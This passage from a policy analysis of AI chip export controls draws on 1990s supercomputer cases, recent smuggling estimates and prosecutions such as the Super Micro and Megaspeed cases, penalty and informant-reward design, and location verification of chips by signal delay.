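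Britain, France and Germany also did not admit American inspectors, but they did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This arrangement might suit allies that host AI chips today. By January 2002, the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, including some for computers so slow that they no longer needed a licence.

### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

The best-documented failure began in February 1996, when IBM applied for a licence to sell a large RS/6000 computer to Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The computer was to ship from Germany, and the German government refused permission in May.

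That same month, IBM's subsidiary in Moscow opened separate talks with Ofort, a Russian firm affiliated with the laboratory's purchasing agent, according to the Justice Department statement in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). Ofort wanted sixteen smaller RS/6000s and fast switches to link them. The subsidiary knew where the computers were going and arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network in Japan. A lorry took the computers from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in October 1996. An IBM employee helped install them, and a seventeenth computer followed in February 1997. Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil-field research.

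The laboratory couldn't get one big computer, so it bought a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) later called the whole system ineffective because it controlled single machines and could not stop a buyer from linking many slower ones. AI chips are designed to be linked, so controls on them should count the total a buyer accumulates.

In 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The Arms Control Association put their value at $650,000. The company said the buyer had described civilian work, such as modelling pollution, so it had thought it needed no licence (Silicon Graphics, 1997). It eventually pleaded guilty to two felony charges.

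Russia's atomic energy minister said in January 1997 that he meant to use the IBM computers to keep the nuclear arsenal safe and reliable, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, so the United States did not need an inspector to discover them. Russia declined to send them back, but after two years of talks it moved them to a civilian computing centre in the same town. China, by contrast, returned a Sun Microsystems computer to the United States in November 1997, after it was found at a military institute in Changsha earlier that year.

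IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) reports that the subsidiary also received a civil penalty of $171,000 and a two-year ban on exports, which the bureau suspended. Both sums were the legal maximum. The penalties were about four times the $2.1 million or so that the sales had brought in, but IBM as a whole earned as much revenue as it lost in penalties in about an hour. Silicon Graphics did not pay its $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties until 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) reports light fines for smaller players, with $40,000 for a Texas company that had sent computers to Arzamas-16 from Germany and $20,000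 for a man who arranged transport.

Whether such fines deter sellers depends on the odds of getting caught. If the IBM subsidiary made a 20 per cent profit, or $420,000, a penalty of $8.67 million meant the sale would lose money on average at any risk of detection above about 5 per cent. Its managers may have thought the risk was lower.

Even so, the controls probably slowed advanced weapons programmes somewhat, though they were irrelevant to beginners. Russia's laboratories went to some trouble to get 21 computers because Russia could not make good ones. Outside observers estimated that it was 3 to 10 years behind the West in computing. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, while a country starting from nothing could design a crude bomb on personal computers.

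### Chips compared with both

| | Weapon-usable nuclear material | Supercomputers in the 1990s | AI chips | Effect on compute security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 1,800 tonnes, mostly military | Hundreds a year to countries of concern | Millions | Hurts |
| Civilian demand | Small | Moderate (weather, oil, universities) | Enormous | Hurts |
| Price | About $34,000 a kilogram in the US–Russian fuel deal | Roughly $100,000 to $600,000 each | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Mixed |
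| Obsolescence | None that matters | Fast | Fast | Mixed |
| Detection | Radiation, if weak or shielded | None at a distance | Power use, for large clusters only | Hurts for small lots |
| Producers | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | American firms, three Japanese, a few in Europe | One foundry for nearly all the most advanced | Helps |

AI chips should be easier to track than nuclear material, mainly because their production is so concentrated. No government ever had one factory through which nearly all the world's enriched uranium passed. A register of chips could include at least all new ones from the start, whereas Russia in 1992 did not know exactly what nuclear material it had.

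Civilian demand is the biggest obstacle to controlling AI chips. Hardly any business needs highly enriched uranium, so a request from an unknown buyer is suspicious, while an order for 500 AI chips is normal. Controls on supercomputers weakened largely because manufacturers wanted to sell them and nobody in government could say which sales were dangerous, and the market for AI chips is far larger.

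An AI chip is expensive enough that its owner will lock it up and insure it, but a small group can still afford sixteen of them.

It is less clear whether obsolescence makes chips easier to control than nuclear material. Uranium stolen in 1992 would still work today, while a stolen chip falls further behind the newest ones every year. That reduces the harm from theft if the concern is a rival at the frontier of AI. It helps much less if the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as a model that can help with making a pathogen, because better algorithms let an old chip do more. Obsolescence also makes it harder to set a threshold. The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades, but an equivalent figure for chips would need revising every year or two. The history of the MTOPS threshold suggests that those revisions would follow sales forecasts.

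Inspecting millions of chips is more manageable than the number suggests, because inspectors visit buildings. Ten million chips in data centres of 5,000 each would occupy 2,000 sites. Visiting each site once would take 19 years at the US Commerce Department's 1998 pace, but the IAEA makes around 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year. Its safeguards budget is roughly €150 million, a tiny sum compared with Nvidia's finances. If the same chips were held in groups of sixteen, there would be 625,000 sites, far more than any inspectorate has ever tried to cover.

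## Tracking chips by licence, record and inspection

The United States has controlled AI chips since October 2022 with much the same tools it used for supercomputers. Sellers check buyers, BIS grants a licence where the rules require one, serial numbers are recorded, and officials occasionally carry out inspections. A complete system would also include notices of resale, proof that old chips have been scrapped, and penalties large enough to deter violations.

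### How many chips have got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. That was probably too low, since CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024.

CNAS got this figure by simulating two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, order in bulk from server makers and pass on part of each delivery. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then drew random values from those ranges many times. The totals ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.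 As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives CNAS's 90 per cent range as 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Its own estimate, which runs to the end of 2025, is in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these are from 2025, three times the figure for 2024.

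Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent of the world total, which puts the total near 20 million and the range for smuggling at about 1.5 to 8 per cent. CNAS compared its figure with China's computing power instead of with sales, and estimated that smuggled chips supplied 1 to 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. If companies sold three million AI chips worldwide that year, a round guess, CNAS's 140,000 smuggled chips would be just under 5 per cent of sales, with a range from under 1 to 27 per cent.

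Even a loss of 3 per cent is large. If ten million chips were sold, a thirtieth of that loss, or 10,000 chips, would let a single buyer repeat GPT-4's training in two months.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share inputs. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The other half of Epoch AI's model starts from known cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI then guesses what fraction of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases came to 200,000, a detection rate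 of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, while 10 per cent would imply two million.

Customs statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Comparing the two countries' records, much as nuclear inspectors check material balances, leaves $3.2 billion unexplained. Differences in how the two customs services classify goods may account for some of that, but the gap is large for that to be the whole explanation.

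### Screening and licensing

A careful seller checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, where BIS names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods and will usually not get one. The seller should also ask what the chips are for and whether the buyer could plausibly use them. Diverters get around the list by buying through new companies that aren't on it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, says a shell company usually imports the chips lawfully into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

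A buyer's funding and electricity supply are harder to fake than its name. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand and did not explain where the money came from. At the H100's rate, 80,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling. A buyer with that many chips must have a landlord and a power supplier, and the seller can call both to check.

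Data-centre landlords know how much power a tenant has reserved, which indicates how many chips it could run. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports that Bain Capital's data-centre company had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site, enough for about 54,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. The company gave the space to another tenant in early 2026 because the United States suspected Megaspeed of smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

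A seller who relied on the Entity List would have found nothing wrong with Megaspeed until BIS listed it on 23 November 2026, although BIS started investigating the company in 2024. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. BIS listed six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the same day as Megaspeed, which was sensible because a buyer can register a new company faster than BIS lists the old one.

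People disagreed about whether the listing changes much. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that BIS had left off a designation that extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods, which include nearly all of Nvidia's chips. But as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS can therefore still refuse Megaspeed a licence for them.

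For most of the period since 2022, a diverter could avoid the licence by buying in Southeast Asia. A rule of January 2025 would have covered sales through third countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Diverters may now move to a sixth country, and the first sign would probably be that country importing many more chips than its data centres can power.

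### Serial numbers and notices of resale

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. Each entry would give a serial number, an owner, an address and a date, and both the seller and the buyer would have to report every transfer. A database of twenty million entries is small by modern standards, but getting owners to keep it accurate would be hard.

Manufacturers already keep records of first sales, which can help trace chips that turn up where they are restricted. In late November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, responded to the discovery of a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. It traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack from it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had the required permits and a signed promise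 that the rack would not be diverted. It has asked the customer, whom it has not named, to explain.

Investigators used the record to trace the rack to its first buyer, but only after someone had found the rack, about a year too late. The record could not show who had owned it since. Jensen Huang told the Senate that chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

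CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip. Smugglers would not file notices, but the register would still show the last lawful owner, who would have to produce the chip or explain its absence. Without the notice requirement, a middleman can claim that he sold the chip and doesn't remember the buyer.

Notices would also expose buyers who split up their orders, because a register could add the orders together. Prosecutors in Singapore say that two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware from a third company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Orders averaging 22 servers attract less attention than a single order for 917. The prosecutors have charged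 five people and six companies, but the charges are still allegations.

The host country also has to keep a record of the chips it receives. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American chips since July 2025 but requires none to import them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Its trade minister has had to ask Nvidia for a list of the company's Malaysian customers. A government that doesn't know which chips came in will struggle to notice that some have left, particularly when, as CNAS reports, smugglers label them as tea or toys.

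### The Super Micro indictment

An end-use check is meant to find what the paperwork doesn't show. In the largest smuggling case so far, people allegedly used a hair dryer to prepare for one of these checks.

Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993, on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The company is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes, and its chief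 executive says the three men deceived it.

Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the prosecution's account from the indictment. Prosecutors say the official customer was a Southeast Asian business, which they call Company-1. In their account, many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped to Taiwan, then to Company-1. Brokers then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 onwards.

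The indictment says that $510 million worth, sold over about three weeks in April and May 2025, went to China. For the rest, it says only that "most" did, so Epoch AI counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion as diverted.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also say Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1 to manage what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had room for all the servers. If that is right, the screening flagged the right customer but failed because senior people with sales to make could undermine it.

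For the visits, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas, used the hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

BIS had reason to expect something like this. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House committee cites a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Epoch AI also notes a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. The broker appears to have got the chips to China anyway.

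An inspector could defeat the dummies by switching the servers on and reading the identity held in each chip, instead of the sticker. The inspector would not need to test many. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An inspector can check for missing servers by asking to see a random sample. If half the servers are gone, a sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing. If only 1 per cent are gone, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 at a large site to have a 95 per cent chance. This only works if the operator gets too little notice to borrow servers from somewhere else.

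Sampling is much worse at catching small thefts. A site with 10,000 chips has about 1,250 servers, and two of those are enough to run Kimi K3. If two were missing, an inspector would have to test about 970 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Random checks would stop anyone from stealing most of a site's chips, but only a full count would reliably reveal that a terrorist group had taken two servers.

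### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed is a harder case, because much of what it did was probably legal. It started in 2023 and rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips themselves went to China.

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave their account of the Megaspeed investigation in November 2026, as reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive (not related to Jensen Huang). Jensen Huang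 later testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month because Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments have disclosed no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

According to a Bloomberg report of December 2025, quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by that November. Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 processors, which leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. No count from BIS's visit seems to be public.

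More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest type at the time, but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand of them, according to Crypto News Navigator, which relays Bloomberg. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips in all. If more than half means more than 68,000 chips, Megaspeed had fewer than 68,000 older ones, and a few thousand Blackwells would not bring the total to 86,000. The "half" may refer to value, or the two counts may come from different visits. Either way, 50,000 is best treated as a rough figure.

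A gap does not prove smuggling either. Some chips could have been in storage or in transit, and customs records show a further batch arriving around November 2025, five months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Epoch AI notes that a server maker, Aivres, reportedly supplied Megaspeed as well. A chip maker's refusal to sell to a customer may have little effect if other companies keep selling its chips to that customer.

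Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Eleven months later, the Malaysian ministry replied that its visits were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone. The Straits Times also reports that Jensen Huang testified that he had a sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026. He says he did not believe he gave her sensitive information, but the relationship makes Nvidia's inspections weaker evidence for either side.

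Gigabyte traced the rack, and financing documents link it to a Shanghai site associated with Alice Huang. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Jensen Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that some were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix has the transcript). Gigabyte has not named its customer, so it is unclear whether the rack was Megaspeed's. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

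Other estimates of the sums involved are higher. Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. The Information, citing people close to Alice Huang, reported that at least $7.5 billion worth of chips had reached Chinese companies through businesses linked to her. These figures measure different things, and only an inventory would settle the matter. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to conduct one. A convincing inventory would need to list serial numbers that someone else could check.

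Reporters found the gap by comparing customs records with a list of what was on the shelves. BIS could do the same for every large buyer in Southeast Asia without a chip registry or any new technology.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, and spent only about $55 million of it on enforcing export controls. That is less than $3 for each H100-equivalent in the world, and it also had to cover every other product BIS controls. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

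Enforcement has produced some results. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the government has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These include the Super Micro case, which a former official says started with BIS.

But some former officials say that money was not the main problem. Four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025, and one put the number at 50 or 60. They blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies, and said that investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false". The New York Times, in a passage reposted as Drudge Retort's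 *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, reported that the Megaspeed case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents working on it. The report did not establish that the email caused the move.

All these sources are anonymous, and investigators often resent the people who overrule them. But the Entity List is public, so anyone can confirm that BIS added nobody to it for more than a year. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* found that BIS had last gone a year without additions in 2008. If the officials are right, doubling the budget would have paid for more inquiries that led to no action.

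### Chips reported as scrap

An owner who wants to divert an old chip can falsely report that it broke. Smugglers probably have little reason to do this while new chips are so easy to get, but they would have more reason to if the other steps got stricter.

If someone collects failure rates from data centres, false reports of scrapped chips would show up as a rate well above that of similar centres. Leonid Smirnov's thefts of uranium at Podolsk show the danger of a fixed allowance for losses. If a register accepted 3 per cent of chips as breakages without question, owners of ten million chips could falsely report 300,000 as broken. It would be safer to keep a chip registered to its owner until the manufacturer has taken back the processor or an inspector has watched someone crush it. Processors are small, so returning them would cost little compared with their value.

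### What a penalty has to do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. CNAS calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, which fits that rule, since the orders in two of them came to $103 million and $120 million. The Act also allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. In the Super Micro case, each defendant faces up to 20 years on the export charge and up to 10 on the smuggling and fraud counts, according to The Washington Times (2026).

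Suppose that a smuggler buys chips for *V* and makes a profit of *mV*. If the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is *p*, the expected gain is

*mV* − *p* × 2*V*

A smuggler expects to lose money only if the chance of a fine is more than half the profit margin. A smuggler with a margin of 40 per cent will therefore be deterred only if the chance of a fine is above 20 per cent.

Real margins vary widely. In the cases Epoch AI lists, one dealer turned about $50 million of chips into $103 million, which would take a 53 per cent chance of a fine to deter. Another turned $180 million into $230 million, which would take a 14 per cent chance. Costs such as transport and brokers' fees would lower both thresholds. Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of smuggling comes to light looks high enough to deter the second dealer, but it includes cases that journalists uncovered, many of which never lead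 to a fine. If half of all detected cases led to a fine, the chance of a fine would be 12.5 per cent, which would deter only smugglers with margins below 25 per cent.

Shell companies make the problem worse because a company created for one deal has nothing left to seize. If the government collects only a fraction *c* of the fine, *p* must exceed *m*/(2*c*).

| Share of the fine collected | Chance needed, 40% margin | Chance needed, 100% margin |
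|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 50% |
| Half | 40% | 100% |
| One fifth | 100% | Impossible |
| One tenth | Impossible | Impossible |

Prison is harder to escape than a penalty on a company, which its owners can dissolve and replace with a new one. The threat of prison should work best on employees, who take a large personal risk for a small part of the profit. If a manager stands to gain $1 million in bonuses and would give up $20 million to avoid the likely sentence, a 5 per cent chance of conviction is enough to deter him. An owner who also values his freedom at $20 million but expects to make $200 million would not be deterred even if conviction were certain.

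The threat of prison also deters only people whom the police can reach. Singapore has shown that it will prosecute, but in China selling export-controlled American chips is not a crime, so dealers there have little to fear unless they travel abroad. Penalties are therefore likely to deter server makers, landlords and their staff, but to have much less effect on the brokers and shell companies between them and the final buyer.

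### Paying people to report smuggling

Smuggling a warehouse full of servers takes many people. Drivers, auditors and the people who build the dummy servers all know something about it, but few of them currently have much reason to tell BIS. CNAS recommends paying them for this information, and a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would set up such a reward scheme.

CNAS models its proposed rewards for informants on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their tips lead to. The commission has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. On the same terms, a tip about the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment could earn an informant $102 million to $306 million if the government won and collected the maximum civil fine. CNAS would also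 let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as they already can when someone defrauds the government.

Rewards would raise *p* at little cost to the taxpayer, and they would help most with the theft of one or two servers from a large site, which is the problem inspectors handle worst. But the SEC mostly fines companies that can pay. If the guilty party is a shell company with no assets, a 30 per cent share of the fine would be worth nothing to an informant who risks his job or worse. A scheme for chips might need to offer a minimum reward from public funds, perhaps a fixed sum for each smuggled chip that a tip helps to recover.

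## Checking where a chip is by signal delay

Registers and inspections show where a chip was when someone last recorded or checked its location. Delay-based location verification can also give evidence of where a chip is now, if the chip is switched on and connected to the internet. It measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back, and uses that time to work out how far away the chip could be at most.

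GPS is an unreliable alternative to measuring signal delay. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and can be faked. An internet address is also unreliable, since an operator can route its traffic through another country.

### From a reply time to a distance

The check needs a "landmark", a server whose position the verifier already knows. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a long random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends the signature back. The landmark checks the signature against a matching public key, which the chip maker keeps on file, and records how long the reply took.

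The random number stops an operator from recording one reply and playing it back later, and the signature stops another machine from answering in the chip's place. Ordinary "pings", the test messages that network engineers use to measure delays, have no such protection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker who manipulates them can make a computer appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen spot.

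If *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip is at most

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Suppose an operator says that its chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request. The signal has to travel both ways in that time, so the chip is at most 500 km away. In practice it is closer, because routers and signing take some of the time. Southern China is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

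An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, so an operator in China can't make a chip look close to Singapore. If the operator holds the reply back for a second, the formula gives a limit of 100,000 km, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth. Mulligan notes that regulators could treat such a wide area as a warning sign.

Radio waves in air travel faster than signals in fibre, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 km per millisecond), and a determined smuggler might send the replies over a chain of radio links. At that speed, a 5-millisecond reply could come from up to 750 km away, and one from southern China would need at least 17 milliseconds. The check still works, but a cautious verifier would assume the higher speed from the start.

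Singapore is an easy case because China is far away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply in not much more than a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. That probably requires a landmark in the same city as the data centre, with a direct connection to it.

Even when a chip is where its owner says it is, its replies often take much longer than the formula's minimum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the link between delay and distance varies with congestion and with how direct the route is. Some methods account for this by measuring how long replies usually take from each place, then combining estimates from several landmarks to find the chip's likely position. This is more precise but less secure. If replies from a Malaysian site usually took 30 milliseconds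 because of a roundabout route, and the verifier accepted anything up to that, a chip in southern China with a direct private cable could reply in 26 milliseconds and pass.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn of this kind of evasion in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, in which smugglers use spare fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem to be elsewhere. A faster cable can cut the extra delay on a route, but it can't bring the total below the limit set by the formula. The verifier should therefore base its cut-off on geographic distance, and put landmarks close enough that chips at their declared locations can meet it.

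### What people have tried

Avellar and Grunewald say that a "rudimentary version" of the check has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Neither account gives a measured error in kilometres. The trial is therefore good evidence that chips already on sale can answer a timed challenge, but little evidence of how precisely they could be located.

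The evidence on accuracy is better for ordinary computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, tested mainly in the United States, that locates internet addresses to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area. An error of that size would be harmless in Malaysia but would matter near a land border. Results from America's dense network also may not carry over to South-East Asia.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google also tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres for security. This suggests that tracking a large fleet is practical. But Google has no reason to fake the locations of its own chips, so its experience doesn't show whether the check would catch a dishonest operator.

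### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which neoclouds outside the United States must now use, is the closest thing to a large-scale deployment. It was voluntary when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware noted at the time, and most of what it does is unrelated to smuggling. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a free service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says that the agent can't change anything on the server, and has published the agent's source code so that customers can check.

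The agent can also run an integrity check, called "remote attestation", daily or on demand. It requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia then compares the measurements with the values it recorded when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the measurements came from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware, but not where the chip was.

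It is less clear how the service finds a chip's location. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that it would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide, citing Reuters, says this is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which usually gets the country right but is less reliable about the city. But Nvidia's introduction to the finished service doesn't mention delays. According to the installation guide, the operator gives the agent a "compute zone", a label that groups servers by site, so the operator chooses the label. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list a "location" field without explaining where its contents come from.

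This matters because Nvidia wants customers to use the tool in audits by BIS. The service can produce an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which proves that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has altered it since. But if the location in the report is only the operator's label, the signature is not evidence that the location is correct. An official should therefore ask to see the reply times.

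Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, but even that would be a very small share of the world's AI chips. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that at the time of the announcement, it was not known when neoclouds would have to comply or which chip generations the rule covered.

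Nvidia's introduction says that integrity checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it can't verify their identity. Nvidia later added monitoring for the A100, which is older still. The H100 demonstration relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity, so the obstacle seems to be Nvidia's service rather than the chip. This is worth fixing because two servers of H200s are enough to run Kimi K3.

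### Software, landmarks and timing

A government that wanted to require the check for all exported chips would have to decide how much of it to build into the hardware. A software agent like Nvidia's is quick to deploy, but *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can disable or remove it. Removing the agent stops the chip from responding but doesn't give it a false location, so the scheme needs a rule for chips that stop responding.

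Firmware is harder to remove, and Avellar and Grunewald favour adding the check through a firmware update. An operator might then reinstall an older version without the check. Chips can refuse older firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that this protection is probably too weak on the H100, so a secure version might need new chips.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that replies never pass through the operator's software. They tested the idea only in simulation, with one chip to a radio cell and no other traffic. To avoid rejecting replies from chips that haven't been moved, the landmark has to accept some that are slower than the fastest. A smuggler can add cable without being detected if the delay it causes stays within the extra time allowed. With ordinary 5G that allowance was 39 milliseconds,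 enough for about 3,900 km of cable. Their faster radio settings cut it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km.

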